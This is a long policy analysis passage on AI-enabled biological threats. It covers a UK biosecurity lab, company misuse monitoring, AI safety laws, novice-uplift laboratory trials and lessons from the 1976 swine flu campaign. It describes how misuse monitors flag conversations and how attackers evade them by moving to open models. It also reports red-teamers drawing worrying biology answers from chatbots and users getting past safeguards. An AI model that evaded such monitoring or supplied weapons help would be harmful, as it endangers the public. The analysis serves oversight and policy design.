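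Two-thirds of the £300 million contributed to the lab is mostly credit for using the companies' own products, which the lab cannot use to pay scientists or buy sequencing machines. The value of the credits depends on how much AI the lab would otherwise have bought. If it would have spent £30 million on AI models, £200 million of credits saves it £30 million and gives it whatever benefit comes from the extra use. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value, because companies normally charge more for using a model than it costs to run.

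Credits can still be useful, because searching for drug candidates or unusual genetic sequences may take a lot of computing, and the lab could not simply buy access to models with fewer restrictions. But the lab's scientists will build their work around two companies' products, and the lab may face a large bill or a difficult change of supplier when the credits run out. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised a similar concern about the earlier memorandum, suggesting that officials who rely on a company's tools may favour it in policy decisions.

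The lab's early work will do little to stop AI from helping an attacker, although press reports, including one from Hindustan Times, listed this as one of its two aims. The government mentions preventing threats in its description of the lab, but says the lab will first concentrate on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. These reduce the harm from an epidemic after it has begun. The AI Security Institute will continue to test what AI models can do.

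When the lab was announced, it had only funding, promises and a plan. The government intends it to be an independent non-profit that can recruit and act as fast as a technology company. It had not yet named a scientific advisory committee, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of its remit and operations were not yet available. The AI Security Institute is an encouraging precedent, since it published its first test results about six months after the Bletchley summit, but a laboratory that has to develop vaccines and detection methods will need longer to show that it works.

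If the government spends the £165 million over five years, the initiative will cost about $44 million a year. It would then break even by lowering the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people worldwide by 0.0044 percentage points. If only British deaths count, it would need to lower that chance by 0.55 points, about twice the total risk of 0.2% to 0.3% that forecasters estimated. Protection against such an attack would therefore not justify the money on national grounds alone. The better argument for the initiative, as for wastewater monitoring, is that it would also help against natural epidemics.

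The announcement met little opposition. Business leaders welcomed it, while Ben Spencer, the opposition's spokesman on AI, called it a "shopping list of projects" without a strategy, according to The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*. The longer-term political risk is that the public comes to see the lab as too close to its sponsors. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) pointed out that Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on behalf of Anthropic, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Few people understand both AI and government, so some movement between the two is hard to avoid. But if a sponsor's model later contributed to a disaster, ministers would have to explain why they had accepted that company's help.

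### How companies watch for misuse

Companies monitor their own models for misuse every day, at almost no cost to the state. Software scans questions and answers for signs of dangerous biology. It can block an answer, pass the question to a less capable model or alert a human reviewer. The reviewer can look at the user's other conversations, then dismiss the alert, close the account or contact the authorities. Anthropic has disclosed five worrying cases among scientists, which shows that this monitoring can catch people with expertise.

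False alarms are a smaller problem here than they were for BioWatch. Suppose people have a million conversations about biology with a model each day, ten of them with harmful intent. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations would produce about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them real. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 84 hours a day, or the work of 11 people, which a large AI company can easily afford. Reviewers can also check the rest of a user's history immediately instead of waiting for more evidence.

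The state pays little because companies pay for the software and the reviewers, but honest researchers have to put up with blocked answers. Reporting also reduces privacy, because a government that is told what people ask a chatbot gets information it might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Clear rules on what companies may pass on, and what officials may do with it, would make a scandal less likely.

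A government that relies on this monitoring also has to trust companies to look properly and report what they find. New federal guidance, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, recommends that developers notify the government of certain incidents. But it is voluntary, and it covers AI agents that act without instructions during training or testing, not people who ask for help with a weapon. A user banned by one company can also try another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, which should help if they do it promptly.

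A company cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. This matters more in biology than in most fields because even a relatively lightweight model can design new bacteriophages, as Hindustan Times notes. Such models often come from universities or small firms, which the testing agreements do not cover.

Monitoring is less useful if attackers can switch to open models. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of attackers who use AI choose a monitored model and monitoring stops half of them, or 30% of the total. If a third of those stopped then switch to an open model and continue, monitoring has stopped only 20%. The figure will fall further as open models improve, because more attackers will start with one and those banned by a company will lose less by switching. Sella Nevo's centre at RAND recommends defence in depth, which combines restricted access and misuse detection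 with checks on materials and the ability to respond to an attack.

### Promises that companies can change

Voluntary cooperation lasts only as long as companies want it to. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

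The argument for these exceptions is reasonable. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the dangerous ability will still be developed, and a less careful company may be the first to sell it. But every company can make the same argument, so a promise with this exception gives the least protection when competition is fiercest. A government that had counted on Anthropic's pause as one of its safeguards would have lost it without a vote or consultation.

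Companies are more likely to keep promises that cost them little. Giving testers early access brings a company free security advice and some public goodwill. Model credits may win future customers. A company that paused could lose billions of dollars and its place in the market. A government can reasonably rely on agreements for access, advice and credits, but it needs something stronger if its plan depends on a company delaying or withdrawing a profitable product.

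### What binding laws would add

Agreements are much faster than laws. The American government published its first joint test results less than three months after it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

California passed an AI safety law in less than a year. Legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a company that can offer a British laboratory £100 million in credits. New York's legislature passed the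 RAISE Act in June 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also allows fines. Neither law requires developers to submit their models to government testers before release. An Illinois bill from February 2025, HB 3506, proposed yearly outside audits, which would give a state some way to check whether a company follows its published plan.

The European Union took much longer but gained stronger powers. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines for developers of these models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

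The US Congress may act next. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to go further and let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

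Rules can also do harm if they are too broad. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, warns that excessive regulation could slow medical research and AI development in the United States, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. A legislature can limit the harm to research and development by writing narrow duties. It could require companies to report suspected biological misuse and to give government testers access to models before release, and let specialists decide the content of the tests and change it as models improve. Companies that already cooperate would have little extra to do, and others could no longer gain an advantage by refusing.

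## Measuring what AI adds in a laboratory: the 2025 trial of novices

Government testers with access to a model still have to choose how to test it. Their options range from quick sets of written questions to laboratory trials that take months.

### From written questions to laboratory work

Question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test are the cheapest tests to repeat, because testers can put the same questions to every new model. Writing good questions is expensive, however. A researcher from the 2025 novice trial estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million, in an article for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Marking written answers adds to the expense. Persaud, Lee and colleagues tried using software to mark them in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use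 Biological Capabilities* (2025), but said that the software's accuracy needed more study.

These tests were most useful when models did badly on them. A model that can't answer virology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a virus, so a low score was good evidence of safety. Now that models outscore experts, testers need to know whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory, and they can't find that out by asking models more questions.

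In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge how dangerous its answers are. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, several experts got detailed and worrying answers from widely available chatbots. David Relman said one chatbot gave him information he hadn't thought to ask for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Red-teaming can't settle that disagreement, because nobody attempts the same task without AI, and an expert may get more out of a chatbot than a novice could. It is more useful for finding faults that companies can fix. The company whose chatbot Relman tested added safeguards afterwards, though he thought they were insufficient.

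Computer-based tasks are closer to real work, because people, or AI agents working alone, have to analyse genetic data, write software or plan an experiment. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could choose specialist biology tools and start using them. Such agents might let people without the usual training use these tools too.

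Testers can also ask novices to write plans and then grade the plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small study that compared how much novices were helped by Reflection's new model and by Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. The study was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody checked whether the plans would work. This comparison is a sensible way to judge what one release adds, but if every developer used it, each could truthfully report little extra danger while the total danger grew.

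Only a wet-lab trial tests whether people can do the physical work, and early ones were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants and another with ten. Neither found a clear effect. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of test. They want future tests to measure separately how well people find information, plan, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure.

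### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which Active Site ran in Massachusetts from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques, most of them undergraduates and half from biological sciences. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

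The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The scientists who judged the participants' samples did not know which group had produced them.

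The tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used only low-risk materials. Their main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

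| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Even there, the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers counted all participants. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks at once, which makes a chance finding more likely.

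After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore help novices a lot, make no difference or even hinder them, although the estimated chance that it helps was about 85%.

The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a few good participants can put their group ahead at every step.

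So few novices succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting such a doubling. A standard sample-size calculation suggests they would have needed about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

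It is also unclear whether real attackers would do better or worse than these novices. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified, so participants had an easier job than an attacker would. But participants had only four hours of AI training and were not allowed to study between sessions. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

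The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member AI companies had an obvious interest in the result, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure before participants started work, which left less room to choose a more favourable one later.

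### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

At first, manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues reported that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials for the DNA task, but only 12 completed it.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for SecureBio and RAND in November 2026. They found that many participants had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the original 56 had made choices that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded at the physical part of the task, compared with 21% of all 56.

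The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. But manual skill was not the only obstacle, because AI models often gave incorrect advice. AI companies can correct bad advice much more easily than they can improve a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and gave better answers to badly worded questions.

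If better advice had led all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials to make workable choices, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. But only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks unless AI had also helped more with producing the virus. That limit is below the 25% success rate at which forecasters put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.7%.

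### A larger effect on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit when 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against using "uplift" as a general label for such studies, partly because the term does not specify what the researchers measured.

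The AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. On the eighth, the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, so there was less for AI to help them find. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where they scored 27.7% against 22.2%. Novices had an advantage in this comparison because they had ample time, while experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which means many participants were not using the models as well as they could.

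Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse goes further than the evidence, because people who did not mention a problem may still have had one, and many of the questions on a biology test may be ones that safeguards should allow.

The two studies used some of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better AI does not explain why one found a much larger benefit. Physical work probably explains much of the difference, though the notebooks show that the laboratory participants also made planning mistakes. A government that pays for another trial should therefore have researchers record where each participant goes wrong, as well as how many finish. If planning is the main obstacle, better models could remove it quickly.

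### The price of a trial and the wait for results

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to METR. The total is around a fifth of the American testing centre's yearly budget. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use another AI model adds little to the total. METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money.

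Companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the trial. The AI group could use GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The analysis of the notebooks came almost nine months after the results. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have finished, and Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

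The METR piece proposes a large trial every six months, alongside quick tests of each new model. The trials would show how far to trust the quick tests. Two trials a year, each at the price of the 2025 trial, would cost $3.8 million. On the earlier break-even figures that count all deaths, this would be worthwhile if it led to decisions that cut a 0.2% yearly risk by about one five-hundredth. Trials large enough to detect a doubling would cost more but could still be good value.

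### What a test result is worth

An invented example shows how to calculate the value of information from a test. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model gives attackers serious uplift. Restricting the model loses 100 units' worth of research and business but prevents all the harm. Leaving it unrestricted results in 250 units of harm if the uplift is serious and none otherwise.

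Without a test, the expected losses are:

- restrict the model: 100;
- leave it unrestricted: 0.3 × 250 = 75.

The government does better to leave the model unrestricted, which has an expected loss of 75. A perfect test would let it restrict the model only when the uplift was serious, reducing the expected loss to 0.3 × 100 = 30. The test is therefore worth up to 75 − 30 = 45.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test detects serious uplift 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. If the government follows the result, its expected loss is

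(0.3 × 0.8 × 100) + (0.3 × 0.2 × 250) + (0.7 × 0.1 × 100) = 24 + 15 + 7 = 46.

Justified restrictions cost 24, needless restrictions cost 7, and the harm that the test missed comes to 15. This test is worth 29.

Delay further reduces the test's value. Suppose the government leaves the model unrestricted while it waits, the result arrives halfway through the period in which the model matters, and costs and harm build up evenly over that period. The result can then improve the government's decision only for the second half, so the test is worth half as much as it would be with an immediate result.

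| Test | Value if the result is immediate | Value if it arrives halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 45 | 22.5 |
| Detects 80% of serious uplift, 10% false alarms | 29 | 14.5 |
| Detects 36% of serious uplift, 5% false alarms | 12.7 | 6.4 |

The last row uses the 2025 trial's 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If such a test finds no uplift, the government should lower its estimate of the chance of serious uplift only from 30% to about 22%, a drop far too small to justify calling the model safe.

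Waiting is more dangerous if the developer plans to let people download the model, because nobody can recall it afterwards. The government would therefore have to restrict the model during the test, at a cost of 50 units for half the period. A perfect test would then be worth only 10 units and the 80% test 2, and the weakest test would not be worth waiting for.

A test is worth most to a government when its options look about equally good. In this example, if the chance of serious uplift is 40%, restricting the model and leaving it alone have the same expected cost, and a perfect test is worth 60. If the chance is 1%, the test is worth 1.5. A test is worth nothing if ministers would make the same decision whatever the result.

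Even a fairly cheap exercise can be valuable if it changes a decision. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own trials, Claude 4 models gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons. This result contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

### Whether to wait for proof

Testing how much AI helps before imposing restrictions can spare researchers needless ones. Many experts had expected AI to help novices much more than it did in the laboratory trial, because it had scored high on written tests. The trial's result gave governments a reason not to overreact.

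People may mistake "no significant difference" for "no risk". Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on attackers' lack of hands-on skill. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, though making explosives and growing viruses take different skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for security, drawing on the laboratory experience of several SecureBio scientists.

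Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes the sceptics' case that finding instructions is much easier than carrying them out. The trial supports this, since 144 of the 153 novices failed to complete the core tasks. But the other nine succeeded, five of them without AI, and an attack needs only one capable person. The low success rate is therefore less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary skill, even though a real attempt would be harder than the trial.

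The trial also tested novices, who start furthest from being able to cause harm. AI might help trained scientists more, because they can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. METR's author says trials with experts would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new. Until someone runs such a trial, a government should not use the novices' results to judge the risk from scientists like those whose accounts Anthropic blocked.

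A METR author offers a sensible way to avoid choosing between early restrictions and a long wait. Companies would build and refine their safeguards before a trial finds serious uplift, and governments would use trial results to decide when those safeguards must work reliably. Good filters take months to develop, so a company that waits for proof of uplift before starting won't have them ready in time. Using filters early also gives developers time to reduce how many legitimate questions the filters block.

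### Political trouble from either result

If a trial finds serious uplift, ministers will face pressure to act at once, objections from companies and questions about why they allowed the model. Would-be attackers may also learn from the published result that AI is worth trying. Zhang and colleagues considered this danger and decided to publish without operational details, because concealing the evidence would make the technology harder to govern. A government that kept its results secret would struggle to persuade companies or the public to accept restrictions.

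A null result is easier to announce but may cause more trouble later. Companies can cite it against regulation, and a finance ministry can use it to justify cutting the testing budget, even though the next model may be more capable. If an attack followed, the minister who had relied on the result would look careless. The trial could also cause a scandal, since paying novices to practise producing viruses sounds alarming even when the virus is harmless.

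Ministers can reduce these risks by announcing before a trial which results would lead to restrictions and how long they will rely on a null result. A METR author suggests that a future gap of, say, 15 percentage points between the two groups would be easier to interpret now that the 2025 trial has shown how novices perform. An expiry date for null results would make it harder to cite the 2025 result as evidence that late-2026 models are safe.

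## Telling the public: the 1976 swine flu campaign and later preparedness campaigns

Governments may run public campaigns to get households to prepare, to win voters' support for other measures, or to get laboratories and DNA suppliers to notice suspicious behaviour. One campaign rarely achieves all three because each audience needs different information. Households need to know what supplies to keep at home, voters need to know why a programme is worth the money, and suppliers need to know whom to call about a strange order.

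The American swine flu campaign of 1976 had the first aim. The government publicly committed itself to countering a severe threat that never arrived. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the campaign from files and interviews, and was written for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977.

### A decision without a probability

In early February 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new strain of influenza related to the 1918 virus, which had killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests indicated that the new strain had spread to more than 200 recruits. On 10 March a federal committee on immunisation recommended vaccinating the whole population, though one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead.

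David Sencer, the director of the CDC, put the committee's advice into a memo that gave the government two weeks to decide. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise them. This was a good reason to order vaccine quickly, but the memo combined that decision with the decision to inject everyone, which the egg supply did not make urgent.

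President Ford's aides warned him that he could not gain politically from a vaccination programme. If no pandemic came, people would remember their sore arms, and if one did, nothing he had done would seem enough. But one aide thought that the memo proposing the programme would leak if Ford rejected it. On 24 March Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected. Nobody spoke, although one scientist later regretted staying silent. Ford announced the programme that afternoon beside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines.

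Ford's health officials told him that a pandemic was "possible" and its probability "unknown". In July he asked whether anything had changed, and they said no, although there had been no further cases anywhere for months and most specialists thought the odds were falling. The officials had never given Ford an estimate that they could lower, so he had no reason to reconsider.

Even a rough number would have helped. Suppose officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 20% in March and thought that, if one was coming, there was a 75% chance of seeing more cases by July. After months without any, they should have lowered their estimate to

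(0.2 × 0.25) ÷ (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) = 0.059, or about 6%.

The officials had refused to give a number because they considered such guesses unscientific and likely to mislead the public. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest asking experts who feel this way what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. The GAO's report, *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), similarly recommended setting points at which officials would formally review any programme that rests on very limited evidence.

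### How long it took and what it cost

Congress approved $135 million within three weeks of Ford's announcement. The first vaccine was due in July, but the manufacturers delivered none until October. Staats blames the delay mainly on uncertainty about who would pay if the vaccine injured people. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers, who would not release vaccine without cover. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that the CDC proposed a compensation law in January, before the outbreak. A member of the Surgeon General's staff returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem."

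Congress settled the question in August by making the federal government answer all claims. It acted after people at an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania fell ill and died of an unknown disease. For a few days, swine flu was a possible cause. Laboratories ruled it out on 5 August and a House committee soon saw less urgency in the bill, but the Senate kept it moving and Ford signed it a week later. A few days of televised funerals, though unrelated to influenza, had moved Congress more than months of warnings about a future epidemic.

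Vaccination began on 1 October, six months after the announcement, and stopped on 16 December. More than 40 million people got a shot through the programme, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. This impressive result looked like a failure because the assistant secretary for health had told Congress that he wanted to reach 95% of the population, about 200 million people. Specialists at the CDC had never imagined vaccinating more than 150 million.

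The campaign also shows that far more people can hear a message than act on it. In an August Gallup poll, 93% of Americans had heard of the programme and 53% intended to get vaccinated. The 40 million who were vaccinated were equivalent to about 27% of adults. Some others would have been vaccinated if the programme had continued, and some could not get vaccine in time. Even so, a government that measures a campaign by how many people have heard of it will greatly overestimate how many have acted.

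Most of the money went on vaccine rather than persuasion. The health department set aside $100 million of the $135 million budget for vaccine, $26 million for grants to states and $9 million for its own expenses, GAO reported in 1977. By September 1978 the department had committed about $103 million, or roughly $2.50 for each person vaccinated. That figure excludes the work of state and local staff and the cost of lawsuits. GAO (1979) counted 3,329 claims against the government totaling $3.16 billion, 23 times the original budget, in addition to 11 that the government had already paid. The final bill could be much lower, because most claims were still pending and claimants often ask for far more than they receive. Still, the claims show that a measure with a modest budget can expose a government to a large and uncertain cost.

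Congress had included the programme's money in a $1.9 billion spending bill, and newspapers made the programme look even more expensive by reporting the bill's total as the price of the vaccinations. Sencer and Millar say the public never lost this impression.

### Coincidences and a real side effect

On 11 October three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination, and news agencies began counting deaths across the country. Laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine.

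Officials could have predicted such deaths from ordinary death rates. A CDC official pointed out afterwards that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so if a million people of that age are vaccinated, 100 to 120 will die within a day for unrelated reasons. The CDC's surveillance staff had expected this, but officials had not warned the public because they feared that fewer people would get vaccinated. The public learned about the deaths from a coroner who suggested on television that the vaccine might be to blame.

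In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, after vaccination. More reports followed, and officials suspended the programme in December. The National Academies' *Immunization Safety Review* later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults.

Estimates of the risk vary. Neustadt and Fineberg give early figures of about one case in 105,000 vaccinations and one death in two million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites about ten extra cases per million, while *Guillain‐Barré syndrome*, a review of research on the disease, gives 4.9 to 5.9 per million. Among 40 million vaccinated people, these rates would produce roughly 200 to 400 cases and, at the early death rate, about 20 deaths.

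The decision could still have been right despite those deaths. The mild pandemic of 1968 killed about 27,500 Americans. Suppose a similar one had arrived after 40 million of the country's 216 million people had been vaccinated, and that the vaccine protected 80% of them, the middle of the range that officials expected. If the vaccinated people had otherwise faced an average risk of dying, the vaccine would have saved about 4,100 lives. The expected number of lives saved would then exceed the 20 deaths from side effects if the chance of a pandemic was more than about one in 200.

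But the government could have protected those lives without vaccinating everyone at once. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that it should have made the vaccine immediately and begun injections only after a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sceptical state officials told them that states could have planned and vaccinated within two months. Sencer and his colleagues feared, with some reason, that the disease would spread faster than that, since the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each reached every major area of the world in under six months. By October, though, the vaccine was ready and there was still no outbreak. Waiting would have risked a delay of some weeks if the virus returned, but it would have spared 40 million people a vaccine they turned out not to need.

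### Who paid politically

The campaign was hardly an issue in the 1976 election and did Ford little visible harm. Officials and their institutions suffered more. Califano replaced Sencer in February 1977, and the news broke while Sencer was at a public meeting. In 1978 the health department asked for $15 million to start a modest influenza programme for people at high risk, and some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a proposal from "the same folks who brought us swine flu".

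The campaign's effect on public trust is less clear. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* refers to an "enduring public backlash" against influenza vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and the campaign might have helped by introducing millions of people to influenza shots. They admitted nobody had good information, and they wrote too early to see any lasting change.

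Both sides of the argument agree that President Ford should not have led the campaign. Sencer and Millar, who ran it, still defend the decision to vaccinate. But they say Ford's involvement made the programme harder to change or stop and led people to suspect a political motive. They would have preferred regular briefings by scientists. Sencer had an interest in defending his own decision, so his admission about Ford's role is more persuasive than his defence of the programme.

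Califano made the next decision more openly. In late January 1977 another strain of influenza broke out in a Florida nursing home, and the only vaccine against it was mixed with the swine flu vaccine. He brought in outside experts alongside the old advisers, let the press and public watch them debate, and accepted their advice to resume vaccination for people at high risk. The Washington Post praised both the decision and the openness of the process. The decision was much easier than Ford's, because the disease had already appeared and only high-risk people would get the vaccine, but openness had few drawbacks for Califano and gave critics less to be suspicious about.

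### What applies to AI-enabled threats

A president or minister considering a public campaign about AI and biological weapons is in a position similar to Ford's in March 1976. Experts describe a severe threat but disagree about its probability, and a year without an attack will look like proof that they exaggerated. A leader can limit the damage by giving a rough probability, saying what would change it, and setting a date to review it. Someone other than the leader should probably make the announcement.

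An information campaign has a large advantage over the 1976 programme because it doesn't carry the risk of paralysis or other side effects from a vaccine, which was the source of most of the legal trouble in 1976. It can still lead people to harm themselves. After the anthrax letters of 2001, many Americans who had not been exposed stocked up on antibiotics, which can have side effects and become less effective with overuse. If a government responded to an AI-enabled threat with a new vaccine or mass medication, it would face all the problems of 1976 again.

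In other ways, an AI-enabled threat is harder to warn the public about. When the influenza season ended, officials knew that no pandemic had come. AI has no such season, so a warning about it can continue until someone decides to end it. Publicity might also influence an attacker, whereas it does not change how influenza spreads.

### Telling professionals instead of everyone

A training cassette for family doctors may have been the most useful piece of communication in 1976. The Minnesota doctor recognised his patient's paralysis as a possible side effect of the vaccine because he had just heard a specialist discuss it on the tape. Within weeks, his report and the others that followed led officials to estimate the risk at about one in 100,000.

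The CDC neglected private doctors. A leading influenza researcher had urged it to send each of them a weekly bulletin, but it did not. Many were confused or indifferent, and private doctors gave only 15% of the vaccinations.

Like those doctors, laboratories and DNA suppliers see unusual events first, and they are few enough for a government to write to each one. A useful alert would describe warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain an order, and name an official to contact. It would cost much less than the other options, and it could also go to private suppliers that the new American screening policy does not cover.

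Such alerts work only if the official who receives them takes them seriously. When a Minnesota health officer first called the CDC about the paralysed patient, the doctor who answered was not interested in an isolated case. The officer searched the medical literature and called again after three more cases. A supplier who reports a strange order and hears nothing may not report the next one, so a government needs to fund investigators before it asks for more reports.

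### Advice for households

Preparedness campaigns since 1976 have mostly asked people to store supplies and make plans. In February 2003, when U.S. officials feared a terrorist attack, they recommended that households keep plastic sheeting and duct tape to seal a room against chemical or biological agents. Shoppers in some cities emptied the shelves. Within days Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, asked people not to start sealing their doors and windows.

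The advice quickly changed behaviour, but buying tape did little to protect anyone. A sealed room may help for a few hours against a passing chemical cloud, but it is of little use in an epidemic, which lasts for months and spreads between people. Officials had also given specific instructions while describing the threat only vaguely, so people could not tell whether to store the tape or use it.

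Sweden chose a broader message. In 2018 it sent a brochure on crisis and war to about 4.8 million households, and in late 2024 an updated version to more than five million. The brochure covers food, water, heating and reliable information, and its advice applies to storms and power cuts as well as attacks. A household that follows the advice will probably benefit at some point even if no attack comes, and the government does not have to predict a particular threat.

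Posting a brochure to every home is a good way to reach people, but the 1976 figures suggest that delivery alone should not be counted as success. A government could survey a random sample of households about what supplies they have stored, once before the brochure arrives and again a few months later. Better still, it could send the brochure to some regions first and compare them with the rest. This would cost little more than the mailing itself.

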